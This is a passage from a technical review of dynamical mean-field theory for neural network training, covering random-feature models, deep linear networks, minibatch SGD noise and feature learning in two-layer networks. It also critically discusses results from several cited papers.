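At $\alpha=0.5$, even with noiseless labels, a fully trained student does better than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1, only if it has more features than inputs. The error starts at 1 and falls at first, so if it ends at 1 or more, it must have risen later in training.

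For $\kappa<1$, much of this error comes from the part of the teacher that the student cannot represent. The student's effective weights always lie in the $m$-dimensional space spanned by the rows of $F$, and a share $1-\kappa$ of the teacher lies outside it. Perpendicular components of a Gaussian input are independent, so this part's contribution to the labels is independent of everything the student can use and acts as label noise with variance $1-\kappa$. If $n>m$, the noise formula for linear regression with $n/m$ examples per parameter gives an extra error of $(1-\kappa)/(\alpha/\kappa-1)$. Adding the unlearnable part $1-\kappa$ reproduces the second line of the formula above. The student therefore overfits even though no noise was added to the labels.

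This explanation does not cover $\alpha<1\le\kappa$, where the student could represent the teacher exactly. Many weight vectors then fit the labels, and gradient flow from zero converges to the solution with the smallest norm of $v$. This solution generally doesn't have the smallest norm of $w$, so the student puts more weight than necessary into directions that the examples don't constrain.

### Growth at the threshold

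At $\alpha=\kappa<1$ there are as many features as examples, and the error has no final value. For small $p$ the cubic equation gives

$$p\tilde R\approx1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^3p}{1-\alpha}} .$$

The square root appears because the eigenvalues reach all the way down to zero. In the two-frequency correlation function it produces a factor $1/(\sqrt p+\sqrt{p'})$, and transforming back to real time yields

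$$C(t,t)\approx0.66\,\frac{(1-\alpha)^{3/2}}{\sqrt\alpha}\,\sqrt t .$$

Bordelon and Pehlevan find the same $\sqrt t$ growth in theory and in simulations. The prefactor here follows from their full correlation function, but the one they print depends on $\alpha$ differently. For $\alpha=0.5$ the formula gives an error of about 3.3 at $t=100$ and 33 at $t=10{,}000$. The number 0.66 also appears in linear regression with label noise at $\alpha=1$, which fits the view that the unlearnable part of the teacher acts as noise.

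Atanasov and colleagues provide a check on the random-feature theory by using random matrix theory instead of effective processes. They treat the same kind of model, with general covariance and minibatch training, and recover the results of an earlier DMFT calculation. With power-law inputs, limited width, like limited data, makes the error level off at a value proportional to $m^{-\nu\chi}$.

### Averaging many students

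Ensembling averages the predictions of students that each have their own random features $F$, while bagging averages those of students that each have their own dataset $X$, as in the earlier regression example. Neither changes the bias, which is again $R(t)^2$. Because $R(t)$ is an average of decaying exponentials, the bias can only fall during training, so any rise in the test error comes from the variance.

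Each kind of averaging removes a different part of the variance. Two students with different features but the same data share the noise that comes from the data, while the noise from their features is independent. Correlating two such students in the effective process gives the limit of infinitely many of them. With $\mu$ the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\kappa$, and $\mu<1$, the final errors are

$$\text{ensembling: }\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{1-\mu^2/\alpha},\qquad \text{bagging: }\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{1-\mu^2/\kappa},\qquad \text{both: }(1-\mu)^2 .$$

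For $\alpha=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.6$, a single student has an error of 3.00. Ensembling reduces it to 0.50, bagging to 0.43, and both together to 0.25. The ensembling limit of 0.50 is also the error of an infinitely wide student here. The excess over this limit is inversely proportional to the number of students, so ten students have an error of $0.50+2.50/10=0.75$.

Either kind of averaging also removes the divergence at $\alpha=\kappa$, so the divergence comes entirely from the combined effect of a particular $F$ and $X$.

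### Letting all the weights move

A random-feature model keeps its first layer fixed. Deep linear networks train every layer, but have no non-linear function between the layers, so the network can still only represent linear functions of its input. The training problem is nevertheless non-linear, because the prediction is a product of weight matrices. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, study such networks in the limit where the number of examples $n$, the number of inputs $d$ and the width $m$ all grow in proportion. With $L$ hidden layers the prediction is

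$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma m}\;a^\top\,\frac{W^{L-1}}{\sqrt m}\cdots\frac{W^{1}}{\sqrt m}\,W^0x .$$

All weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1, and $\gamma$ is the richness parameter, explained below.

To average over the initial weights, one first has to separate them from what training adds. Two vectors per layer are enough to do this. The vector $h^0=\frac1\alpha X^\top\Delta$ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by the current mistakes, and $h^\ell$ is the result of sending it forward through the network to layer $\ell$. The vector $g^\ell$ starts from the output weights $a$ and travels backwards. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes a hidden matrix by a simple outer product:

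$$W^\ell(t+1)=W^\ell(t)+\frac{\eta\gamma}{\sqrt m}\,g^{\ell+1}(t)\,h^\ell(t)^\top .$$

So the matrix at any time is its random starting value plus a sum of products of vectors that the theory already tracks. In the path integral each initial matrix appears linearly in the exponent, just like the data matrix, and one averages over it in the same way. This again needs no replicas. For the middle layers the result is

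$$h^\ell(t)=u^\ell(t)+\sum_{s<t}\Big[R_h^{\ell-1}(t,s)+\eta\gamma\,C_h^{\ell-1}(t,s)\Big]g^\ell(s),$$

with a mirror-image equation for $g^\ell$. The noise $u^\ell$ has the correlations of the layer below. The response $R_h^{\ell-1}$ is an echo, which arises because the forward and backward signals pass through the same initial matrix. The term with $\eta\gamma$ is what the layer has learned. All of these variables stay Gaussian in the limit, even though the training loss is not convex.

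This is possible because the network is linear, so one can add up the examples first and send a single vector through the layers. A non-linear network needs a separate signal for every example. A later section covers what DMFT can do for non-linear networks.

However, responses no longer depend only on the time difference, so one has to solve for $C$ and $R$ together, step by step. For residual networks, the theory needs response functions between all pairs of layers, and their number grows as $L^2$. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that solving the equations for $T$ training steps still takes less computation than training such a network directly when $LT^2$ is much smaller than $m^2n$.

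### What the richness parameter does

The factor $1/\gamma$ makes the output small, and the learning rate contains a factor $\gamma^2$ to compensate. The weights then have to move further, in proportion to $\gamma$, to produce the same change in the prediction. A network with one weight per layer shows the consequence. Let $f=ab/\gamma$ with a target $y$, and start from $a=1$ and $b=0$. Gradient flow with rate $\gamma^2$ conserves $a^2-b^2$, and it gives

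$$\frac{df}{dt}=(y-f)\,(a^2+b^2)=(y-f)\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2f^2} .$$

Learning starts at the same rate for every $\gamma$. As $f$ approaches a target of 1, the rate stays at 1 for $\gamma$ near zero but rises to 2.2 for $\gamma=1$ and to 10 for $\gamma=5$. When $\gamma$ is small, the weights barely change and the network behaves like a kernel method with fixed features, a regime called lazy training. When $\gamma$ is large, the layers adapt to the task, which speeds up further learning. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's deep-network simulations, increasing $\gamma$ likewise accelerates training but leaves the initial slope of the test error unchanged.

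Richness can also improve a scaling law. On power-law data a lazy network learns as $t^{-\chi}$. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that wide linear networks in the rich regime learn as

$$t^{-2\chi/(1+\chi)}\quad\text{if }\chi<1,\qquad t^{-\chi}\quad\text{if }\chi\ge1 .$$

For a hard task with $\chi=1/3$, the exponent rises from $1/3$ to $1/2$, so halving the error takes four times as much training instead of eight.

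A rough estimate for one hidden layer reproduces this exponent. Suppose that by time $t$ the student has learned the directions up to $k^*$. For $\chi<1$ the length of the learned weight vector grows as $(k^*)^{\nu(1-\chi)/2}$. By the equation for $df/dt$, all learning rates grow in proportion to this length once it is large, so direction $k^*$ is being learned when $(k^*)^{-\nu}(k^*)^{\nu(1-\chi)/2}\,t\approx1$. Solving for $k^*$ and inserting it into the remaining error $(k^*)^{-\nu\chi}$ gives the exponent above. For $\chi\ge1$ the length stops growing or grows only logarithmically, so there is no lasting gain.

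Bordelon and Pehlevan report the same exponent for deeper networks and show simulations with four hidden layers. But the same rough estimate gives a speed-up that increases with depth, about $t^{-0.71}$ for four hidden layers at $\chi=1/3$. The estimate assumes that learned weights dominate every layer, which may take longer than the simulations ran. Until someone tests this, the result for one hidden layer seems more secure than the claim that depth makes no difference.

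### Width, depth and learning rates

The test error is the sum of the error that remains after averaging over many datasets and initialisations, the variance from limited width, with a prefactor $1/(\kappa\gamma^2)$, and the variance from limited data, with a prefactor $1/\alpha$. Limited width and data also change the first term, mostly by slowing training down, so averaging any number of narrow networks does not reproduce the behaviour of one wide network.

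Whether a wider network trains better depends on how $\gamma$ changes with the width. Bordelon and Pehlevan compare two conventions:

- In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation, $\gamma$ falls as $1/\sqrt\kappa$. Wider networks are therefore lazier, and at a fixed learning rate they can train more slowly than narrow ones.
- In the maximal-update parameterisation ($\mu$P), $\gamma$ does not depend on the width. Wider networks then converge faster, and the benefit persists throughout training.

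The same difference determines whether a learning rate tuned on a small model can be reused on a large one. This would be useful because tuning a large model directly means training it many times, which takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 that reusing the learning rate works well in practice with $\mu$P. The DMFT equations suggest that this is because the learned part of each layer is proportional to $\eta\gamma$, which stays constant with width in $\mu$P but falls as $\eta/\sqrt\kappa$ in the NTK parameterisation. A wider NTK network therefore needs a larger $\eta$ to compensate. In both theory and simulations, the best learning rate increased with width for the NTK parameterisation and stayed approximately the same for $\mu$P.

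To study depth, Bordelon and Pehlevan use residual networks, in which each hidden layer adds $\frac{\beta}{\sqrt m}W^\ell h^\ell$ to its input instead of replacing it. At the start of training, the contributions of different layers are nearly independent, so their variances add up to about $L\beta^2$. If $\beta$ is fixed, the signal grows without bound as layers are added. In their experiments with $\beta=1$, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude between shallow and deep networks. With $\beta=\beta_0/\sqrt L$, the total variance stays fixed, the training curves converge as $L$ increases, and the best learning rate barely changes.

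Limited data have much the same effect as in linear regression. A four-hidden-layer network fits a small training set faster than a large one, and after long training, adding data can raise the test error at some values of $\alpha$. With a fresh batch at every step, this overfitting peak disappears and the test error falls steadily as width and batch size increase.

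## What does minibatch noise change?

Most of the results so far concern gradients computed over the whole training set. In practice, people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each update on a small random subset of the examples (a minibatch), because full gradients take a lot of computation on large datasets. DMFT can include this randomness by giving every training example one extra random variable. The noise can raise the final test error in regression, but in some harder problems it lets training find solutions that full-batch descent misses.

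### An on/off variable for every example

Let $s_i(t)$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the batch at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Its average $b$ is the batch fraction. In the regression problem, one SGD step of length $\eta$ is then

$$w(t+\eta) = w(t) + \frac{\eta}{\alpha b}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\,s_i(t)\,\Delta_i(t),$$

where $X_i$ is the input of example $i$ and $\Delta_i$ its residual. Dividing by $b$ keeps the average gradient the same for every batch size.

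Only one term in the exponent of the path integral changes: the residual that multiplies $\hat h_j$ becomes $s_i\Delta_i/b$. The selection does not depend on $X$, and $Z$ equals 1 for every sequence of batches, so one can average over both the data and the batches without replicas. Since each example has its own $s_i$, the integral over examples still splits into identical factors, and the typical example carries a single on/off variable $s(t)$:

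$$\Delta(t) = z(t)+\varepsilon-\frac{1}{\alpha b}\int_0^t R(t,t')\,s(t')\,\Delta(t')\,dt' .$$

The echo therefore builds up only while the example is in the batch. The noise in the weight equation changes in the same way:

$$\langle\xi(t)\xi(t')\rangle=\frac{1}{\alpha b^2}\big\langle s(t)s(t')\,\Delta(t)\Delta(t')\big\rangle .$$

For a given history of $s$, the residual is still Gaussian, but its distribution over the training set is not, because the histories differ between examples. For other losses, the slope of the loss replaces $\Delta$. Mignacco and colleagues derived the process in this form for their Gaussian clusters.

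### Why ordinary SGD needs care in continuous time

Ordinary SGD draws a new batch at every step. At two different steps, $s(t)$ and $s(t')$ are independent and the average of their product is $b^2$, which cancels the $1/b^2$ in the noise. Only within a single step is the average $b$, which makes the variance $1/b$ times as large. Over a training time $t$ there are $t/\eta$ steps, and their extra variance adds up to about

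$$\frac{t}{\eta}\cdot\eta^2\cdot\frac1\alpha\Big(\frac1b-1\Big)C_\Delta = \frac{\eta\,t}{\alpha}\Big(\frac1b-1\Big)C_\Delta .$$

This goes to zero with the step length, so at fixed $b$ the continuous-time limit is plain gradient flow, with no effect from the batches.

To keep it, Mignacco and colleagues let examples stay in the batch for a while. In their persistent SGD, an example outside the batch enters during a step with probability $\eta/\tau$, and an example inside leaves with probability $(1-b)\eta/(b\tau)$. It is out for an average time $\tau$ and in for an average time $b\tau/(1-b)$, which gives the batch fraction $b$. The selection variable then has the correlation

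$$\langle s(t)s(t')\rangle=b^2+b(1-b)\,e^{-|t-t'|/(b\tau)},$$

whose second part survives as $\eta\to0$. Setting $\tau=\eta/b$ makes the memory one step long and recovers ordinary SGD.

### Classifying Gaussian clusters

Mignacco and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of their cluster data, both with the logistic loss. The first has two clusters centred on opposite points, one for each label. The second has three clusters in a row. The middle one contains half of the examples and has label $-1$, and the outer two have label $+1$. For this version, the classifier predicts $+1$ when the squared signal exceeds a threshold, which makes the training problem non-convex.

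The predictions matched simulations of the two-cluster problem with only 500 parameters, two examples per parameter, and batch fractions of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Training accuracy reached 100%, while the test error stayed well above zero. With smaller batches, the test error reached its minimum later and was lower at the end of the runs. Weight decay in full-batch descent had a similar effect without the delay. In the three-cluster problem, with $\alpha=3$ and batch fractions of 0.2 and 0.3, smaller batches and stronger weight decay both led to smaller weights. Mignacco and colleagues conclude that minibatch noise acts as a regulariser.

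However, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the noise. The update rule sums the batch gradients without dividing by $b$, so a run with $b=0.1$ follows the average gradient ten times more slowly than a full-batch run. This alone would delay the minimum. If the test error is rising, slower training also gives a lower error at any fixed late time. In the two-cluster problem, full-batch descent from zero weights reaches the lowest achievable error at its first step and then gets worse. The missing factor also makes weight decay stronger relative to the data. In the three-cluster runs with $b=0.2$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the average update is that of full-batch descent with a coefficient of 0.5. The largest coefficient in the full-batch comparison is 0.3. This difference could account for much of the smaller weight norm.

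Persistence itself did not help in the two-cluster problem. The lowest error reached during training decreased as $\tau$ became shorter and the algorithm approached ordinary SGD.

### Recovering a hidden signal

The clearest benefits of SGD appear in problems with many bad local minima. In noiseless phase retrieval, the label is the absolute value of the teacher's signal, and the student has to find the teacher's weights up to an overall sign. Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021), in *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, compared several algorithms on this problem using the loss $\frac14(u^2-v^2)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the student's and teacher's signals. They divided the gradient by $b$ so that training times were comparable across batch sizes. In principle, one example per parameter is enough to determine the weights, and approximate message passing finds them above $\alpha=1.13$,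 but gradient descent needs far more data.

At $\alpha=3$, with 1,000 parameters and a starting overlap of 0.2 with the teacher, they ran each algorithm on 500 random datasets for 100,000 steps. The share of runs that reached zero training error, which here means perfect recovery, was:

| Algorithm | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 9% |
| Ordinary SGD, $b=0.5$ | 30% |
| Persistent SGD, $b=0.5$, about 100 steps in and 100 steps out | 99% |

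The full-batch runs spent long periods on plateaus, interrupted by sudden jumps. Persistent SGD did not stay on the plateaus for long. Each of its two parameters worked best at an intermediate value. If examples stay in or out of the batch for too long, training stalls until the batch changes, and if they switch too quickly, the algorithm behaves like full-batch descent.

From random starting weights at $\alpha=2.5$, the median persistent run also recovered the teacher, while the median full-batch run got stuck. The recovery time was consistent with logarithmic growth in $d$. An earlier study found that full-batch descent needs about $\alpha=6$ at similar sizes.

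The overlap with the teacher does not by itself determine whether full-batch descent avoids the traps. On one dataset with $\alpha=2$, all 50 runs that started at an overlap of 0.8 recovered the teacher, but some runs that started lower reached 0.8 and got stuck there.

Adding white thermal noise to full-batch descent also helped at intermediate temperatures, but that noise has a fixed size and has to be switched off at the end. Minibatch noise vanishes on its own at the solution, because every example has zero gradient there, provided the labels are noiseless.

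The DMFT predictions agreed well with the average of many simulations, including those of persistent SGD at $\alpha=3$ from a starting overlap of 0.7. The success rates in the table come from simulations alone. Solving the phase retrieval equations by sampling becomes too hard at long times.

Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, therefore chose a related problem with easier equations. Each label is a random quadratic function of the teacher's weights,

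$$y_i=\frac1d\sum_{j<k}J^{(i)}_{jk}\,w^*_jw^*_k ,$$

with known, independent Gaussian coefficients $J^{(i)}_{jk}$. The overlap with the teacher, $C$ and $R$ now obey closed equations, apart from averages over the on/off variable, which one can estimate from about 1,000 random histories. They started from an overlap of $10^{-4}$, measured how long each algorithm took to approach the teacher, and fitted a power law that diverges at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The fitted threshold was 2.28 for full-batch descent, 2.26 for $b=0.2$ and 1.84 for $b=0.1$.

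The shift at $b=0.1$ is large, but the difference between 2.26 and 2.28 is too small to mean much in a fit like this. The batches were drawn independently at every step, with step length $\eta=0.1$. By the estimate above, the extra noise is proportional to $\eta(1/b-1)$, so it is a little over twice as strong at $b=0.1$ as at $b=0.2$, and it would vanish as $\eta\to0$. The thresholds therefore depend on the step length as well as on $b$.

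Kamali and Urbani attribute the advantage to what happens before recovery. Near the threshold, training first settles into a state with almost no overlap with the teacher and later escapes from it. In full-batch descent this state ages, meaning that the weights change more and more slowly as training continues. Minibatch noise keeps driving the weights, so they reach a steady state whose correlations depend only on the time difference. Kamali and Urbani leave open how the escape from this steady state determines the threshold. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) measures the noise strength in such steady states by an effective temperature, defined by the ratio of fluctuations to responses. Whether it is a temperature in the thermodynamic sense is an open question.

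In both recovery problems, only the teacher and its mirror image fit the data perfectly, whereas a large, overparameterised neural network has whole regions of perfect fits.

### Small batches as random visits

Batches that contain a tenth or half of the dataset are unusual in practice. Another way to keep the noise in continuous time is to shrink the batch fraction together with the step length, which describes small batches. The quantity to hold fixed is

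$$a=\frac{\eta}{\alpha b},$$

the weight that one visit gives to one example. In the usual conventions for SGD it is the learning rate divided by the batch size. A visit adds $a\Delta_iX_i$ to the weights, and because $X_i$ has length close to 1, it reduces that example's own residual from $\Delta_i$ to $(1-a)\Delta_i$.

The visits to a given example then occur at random moments with an average rate $1/(\alpha a)$, so one epoch, in which SGD visits each example once on average, lasts a time $\alpha a$. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models*, proved that the signal of a typical example obeys

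$$u(t)=z(t)-a\sum_{t_k\le t}R(t,t_k)\,\ell'\big(u(t_k^-)\big),$$

where $t_k$ are the visits and $t_k^-$ is the moment just before one. Their models allow labels and predictions that depend on a fixed number of projections of the input. The limit is the same for batches of one example and for batches that grow as any power of $n$ below the first, as long as $a$ is the same. In a test, batches of one and of $n^{1/3}$ examples gave nearly identical curves. The equation is also cheaper to simulate than the full-batch one, because the sum over the past has only a few terms.

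A common alternative replaces the random visits with Brownian motion of the same mean and variance. Nishiyama and Imaizumi studied this version, which they call stochastic gradient flow:

$$dw=-\frac1\alpha X^\top\ell'(Xw)\,dt+\sqrt{\frac a\alpha}\,\sum_{i=1}^nX_i\,\ell'(u_i)\,dB_i ,$$

with an independent Brownian motion $B_i$ for every example. (Mignacco and colleagues use the same name for the continuous limit of persistent SGD, which is a different process.) The effective equation for an example becomes

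$$u(t)=z(t)-\frac1\alpha\int_0^tR(t,t')\,\ell'\big(u(t')\big)\Big[dt'+\sqrt{\alpha a}\,dB(t')\Big].$$

Nishiyama and Imaizumi call $a$ a temperature, and *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) treats the ratio of step size to batch size the same way. In Nishiyama and Imaizumi's logistic-regression test, with 1,024 parameters, 2,048 examples and batches of 10, the theory matched real SGD's training and test errors well at several temperatures. For general losses, their theorem covers only a limited training time, which shrinks as $a$ grows. Fan and Wang's theorem holds for any fixed number of epochs.

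### What the noise costs in linear regression

With squared error, random visits and Brownian motion predict the same training and test errors, however large $a$ is. The equations are linear, so these errors depend only on the mean and variance of the noise. Nishiyama and Imaizumi reduce them to

$$E_{\text{train}}(t)=E^0_{\text{train}}(t)+a\int_0^tH_2(t-s)\,E_{\text{train}}(s)\,ds,$$

$$E_{\text{test}}(t)=E^0_{\text{test}}(t)+a\int_0^tH_1(t-s)\,E_{\text{train}}(s)\,ds,\qquad H_k(t)=\int\rho(\lambda)\,\lambda^ke^{-2\lambda t}\,d\lambda .$$

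The superscript 0 marks the gradient-flow errors, and $\rho$ is the Marchenko–Pastur density. The integrals add up the noise from earlier updates. Each update's noise is proportional to the training error at that time and fades as training continues. Paquette and colleagues had already derived equivalent equations with random matrix theory.

The noise slows learning at the start. The test error initially falls at the rate $2-a(1+\sigma^2)$, compared with 2 for gradient flow. What it does at the end depends on $\alpha$. Below $\alpha=1$ the student fits every label, the noise dies out, and the final test error is exactly that of gradient flow. Above $\alpha=1$ the residuals never vanish. Since $H_1$ and $H_2$ both integrate to $1/2$, the final errors are

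$$E_{\text{train}}=\frac{\sigma^2(1-1/\alpha)}{1-a/2},\qquad E_{\text{test}}=\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{\alpha-1}+\frac a2\,E_{\text{train}} .$$

For $\alpha=2$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$ this gives:

| Weight per visit, $a$ | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient flow) | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.203 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

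At $a=2$ the errors diverge, because each visit to a sample then only flips the sign of its residual. In this model minibatch noise never improves the final test error. Lowering the learning rate late in training removes the error that the noise adds.

### Where the two descriptions differ

Even in linear regression, the two descriptions give different results for individual examples. When $a=1$ and the effects of the other examples are switched off, SGD has not visited about 37% of the examples after one epoch, so their residuals are unchanged, and it has reduced all the other residuals to exactly zero. Under Brownian motion, no residual is exactly zero, and half are below 22% of their starting size. The two distributions have the same mean and mean square, both 0.37 for a starting residual of 1.

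Fan and Wang confirmed this in simulations with 8,000 examples, 10,000 parameters and $a=0.8$. The two processes had matching training error, weight norm and overlap with the teacher, but they differed in the share of training examples with a signal between $-1$ and 1, and DMFT predicted the difference.

With a non-linear model, the shape of the distribution feeds back into the errors. Fan and Wang trained students with a tanh or sine output for four epochs at $a=3$, then continued with gradient flow until convergence. They used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For tanh, SGD and the Brownian version drifted apart during the four epochs but came together again under gradient flow, probably because they had been fluctuating differently around similar minima. For sine, the gap remained, and SGD ended with a higher overlap with the teacher and smaller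 weights. It had reached a different kind of minimum, which DMFT also predicted.

The difference shrinks as $a$ decreases. In the tanh model, the Brownian version was accurate at $a=0.5$ and clearly inaccurate at $a=2.5$. As $a$ goes to zero, the visits become frequent and tiny, their fluctuations average out, and both versions converge to gradient flow.

### One pass through the data

The two versions also agree when data are plentiful. If $\alpha$ goes to infinity at fixed $a$ and $t$, the chance that SGD has already visited a given example is about $t/(\alpha a)$, which vanishes. The memory term in the example equation disappears and $u(t)=z(t)$, as for a fresh example. The noise in the weights remains, because its strength depends on $a$ and not on $\alpha$. Without weight decay, the student–teacher overlap $m$ and the average squared weight $C(t,t)$ then obey

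$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\langle v\,\ell'\rangle,\qquad \frac{dC(t,t)}{dt}=-2\langle u\,\ell'\rangle+a\,\langle(\ell')^2\rangle ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian signals whose covariances are $m$, $C(t,t)$ and 1. These are one-pass equations of the kind that Saad and Solla solved. The last term is the only trace of the noise, and without it the equations describe gradient flow on the test error. For squared error the excess test error settles at $a\sigma^2/(2-a)$, which is the large-$\alpha$ limit of the formula above. In Fan and Wang's simulations with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 20, the multi-pass curves approached the one-pass curve as $\alpha$ grew.

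Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023), in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, proved the one-pass result for Gaussian inputs with a general covariance. Each eigendirection of the covariance has its own overlaps, and the directions influence one another through the averages over $u$ and $v$. The dynamics still have no memory. Fan and Wang point out that when the regulariser is not quadratic, the overlaps alone no longer determine the motion, and one has to follow the whole distribution of the weights.

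At finite $\alpha$, random visits can also let the student learn labels that have zero correlation with the teacher's signal $v$, such as the cubic from the first section. Fan and Wang calculate how this begins when training starts with no overlap. By an early time $t$, a fraction $t/(\alpha a)$ of the examples has already had a visit, which has shifted the signal by $-a\ell'$. The result is

$$\frac{dm}{dt}\approx-\frac{t}{\alpha a}\,\Big\langle v\,\ell'\big(u-a\,\ell'(u,v),\,v\big)\Big\rangle .$$

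The average is non-zero for suitable output functions whenever some labels indicate the sign of $v$ on average. The overlap therefore starts to grow in proportion to $t^2$ within the first epoch, because sampling with replacement picks some examples twice.

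## Can the method explain feature learning and overfitting in non-linear networks?

DMFT can explain both in simple cases, such as a network with one non-linear hidden layer. A network learns features when its hidden units adapt to the parts of the input that determine the labels, and it overfits when it reproduces the noise in its training labels. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far. In its model, a wide network learns the teacher's direction early, fits the noise much later, and loses most of its alignment with the teacher while doing so. Most of these results come from calculations in a simplified version of the network, and only those about the early part of training are proved.

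### The network and the teacher

The student has $m$ hidden units and predicts

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each unit has its own $d$ input weights $w_i$, and $\phi$ is a non-linear function. The labels come from a single-index teacher, which depends on the input through one direction only:

$$y=g(w^*\cdot x)+\varepsilon .$$

The inputs are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. Training keeps the average square of each $w_i$ at 1, so the signal $w_i\cdot x$ on a fresh example is a standard Gaussian. Gradient flow on the squared error changes both layers. In time units that match the regression problem,

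$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\nu_i w_i+\frac{a_i}{\alpha}\,X^\top\big[\Delta\,\phi'(Xw_i)\big],\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt}=\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n\Delta_\mu\,\phi(x_\mu\cdot w_i),$$

where $\Delta_\mu$ is the residual on example $\mu$ and $\nu_i$ keeps the length of $w_i$ fixed.

The test error depends on two kinds of overlap, $q_i=\frac1d w_i\cdot w^*$ between a unit and the teacher, and $C_{ij}=\frac1d w_i\cdot w_j$ between two units:

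$$E_{\text{test}}=\sigma^2+\langle g^2\rangle-\frac2m\sum_i a_i\hat\psi(q_i)+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,\psi(C_{ij}).$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the average of $\phi(u)\phi(u')$ over two Gaussian signals with correlation $c$, and $\hat\psi(q)$ is the average of $\phi(u)g(v)$ over signals with correlation $q$. If the teacher uses the same function as the hidden units, $\psi$ and $\hat\psi$ are identical.

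Montanari and Urbani first let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $\alpha=n/d$ and the width $m$ fixed, then let $m$ grow with $\alpha/m$ fixed. Since the network has about $md$ weights, $\alpha/m$ is the number of training examples per weight, and it is 0.3 in most of their cases with a teacher. The dataset therefore grows with the network, and the width stays far below the input dimension $d$.

### A Gaussian substitute for the network

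Solving the DMFT equations by sampling, as for the perceptron, would require $m$ coupled signals per example, making long times and large widths very hard to reach. Montanari and Urbani avoid this with an approximation. The mistake on each example is a random function of all the weights, and they replace it with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. This effectively replaces products of inputs such as $x_jx_k$ with independent Gaussian coefficients, as in the random quadratic labels of Kamali and Urbani.

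This leaves the formula for the test error unchanged, because the formula contains only covariances. It has no effect if $\phi$ is linear, but for non-linear $\phi$ it alters the training dynamics by an amount that the theory does not control.

In return, the equations close again. The residual of a typical example obeys

$$\Delta(t)=z(t)+\varepsilon-\frac1\alpha\int_0^t\Sigma(t,s)\,\Delta(s)\,ds,\qquad \Sigma(t,s)=\frac1m\sum_{i,j}a_i(t)\,a_j(s)\,\psi'\big(C_{ij}(t,s)\big)\,R_{ij}(t,s),$$

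where $R_{ij}$ is the response of unit $i$ to a push on unit $j$. With one linear unit and $a=1$, $\Sigma$ equals $R$ and the equation is the one from linear regression. If all output weights start at the same value $a_0$ and the input weights start at random, the hidden units remain statistically identical. The theory then has only four two-time functions, the correlation and response of a single unit and those of a pair, plus $a(t)$ and $q(t)$. One can step these forward on a time grid without any sampling.

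### Learning first, overfitting later

Suppose $a_0$ does not depend on the width. For large $m$, two different hidden units have nothing in common except their components along the teacher, so their overlap is $q^2$. Training then reduces to two ordinary differential equations:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=a\,(1-q^2)\big[\hat\psi'(q)-a\,\psi'(q^2)\,q\big],\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\hat\psi(q)-a\,\psi(q^2).$$

Montanari and Urbani use $\psi(c)=\hat\psi(c)=0.9c+c^3/6$ as an example. At the start $q=0$, and because $\hat\psi'(0)=0.9$ is not zero, all units immediately begin to align with the teacher. Training ends at $q=1$ and $a=1$, where the student equals the teacher. With $\sigma=0.3$, the test error falls from about 1.16 to 0.09, the variance of the label noise, and the training error falls with it.

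The two errors agree because the echo is tiny. Its strength in the equation for the residual is of order $a^2/\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is proportional to $m$. A bound by Bartlett from the 1990s leads to the same conclusion, since such a network can fit noise of size $\sigma$ only if its average output weight is at least of order $\sigma\sqrt\alpha$. The output weights must therefore grow from order 1 to order $\sqrt m$ before the network can overfit.

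They do grow, but slowly. A larger $a$ lets the network fit slightly more of the noise, which pushes $a$ up at a rate of order $1/m$. Montanari and Urbani calculated the first correction to the equations above and found that it grows in proportion to $t/m$, so the equations fail when $t$ is comparable to $m$. On that time scale $a$ reaches order $\sqrt m$, the training error falls to zero and the test error rises.

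At the same time $q$ falls to about $1/\sqrt m$, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. If all units kept pointing along the teacher while $a$ grew to $\sqrt m$, the output would be far too large. In the numerical solutions $aq$ stays near 1, so the linear part of the student's overlap with the teacher, $0.9\,aq$, survives, while the cubic part, $aq^3/6$, shrinks as $1/m$. The network ends up with roughly the best linear approximation of the teacher, plus a random non-linear function that fits the residuals. Montanari and Urbani's formulas give a final test error between 0.26 and 0.30 in this example, about three times the minimum, so the best time to stop is before $t$ reaches order $m$.

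### The initial scale of the output weights

The outcome changes if the output weights start large, with $a_0=\hat a_0\sqrt m$ and $\hat a_0$ independent of the width. This is the lazy regime, which corresponds to the NTK parameterisation of the deep linear networks, while an $a_0$ of order 1 corresponds to $\mu$P.

| Time | $a_0$ of order 1 | $a_0=\hat a_0\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t\sim1/m$ | Almost no change | Learns the linear part of the teacher; the input weights barely move |
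| $t\sim1$ | Learns the direction; both errors approach $\sigma^2$ | Input weights move and begin to fit noise; the test error stays constant |
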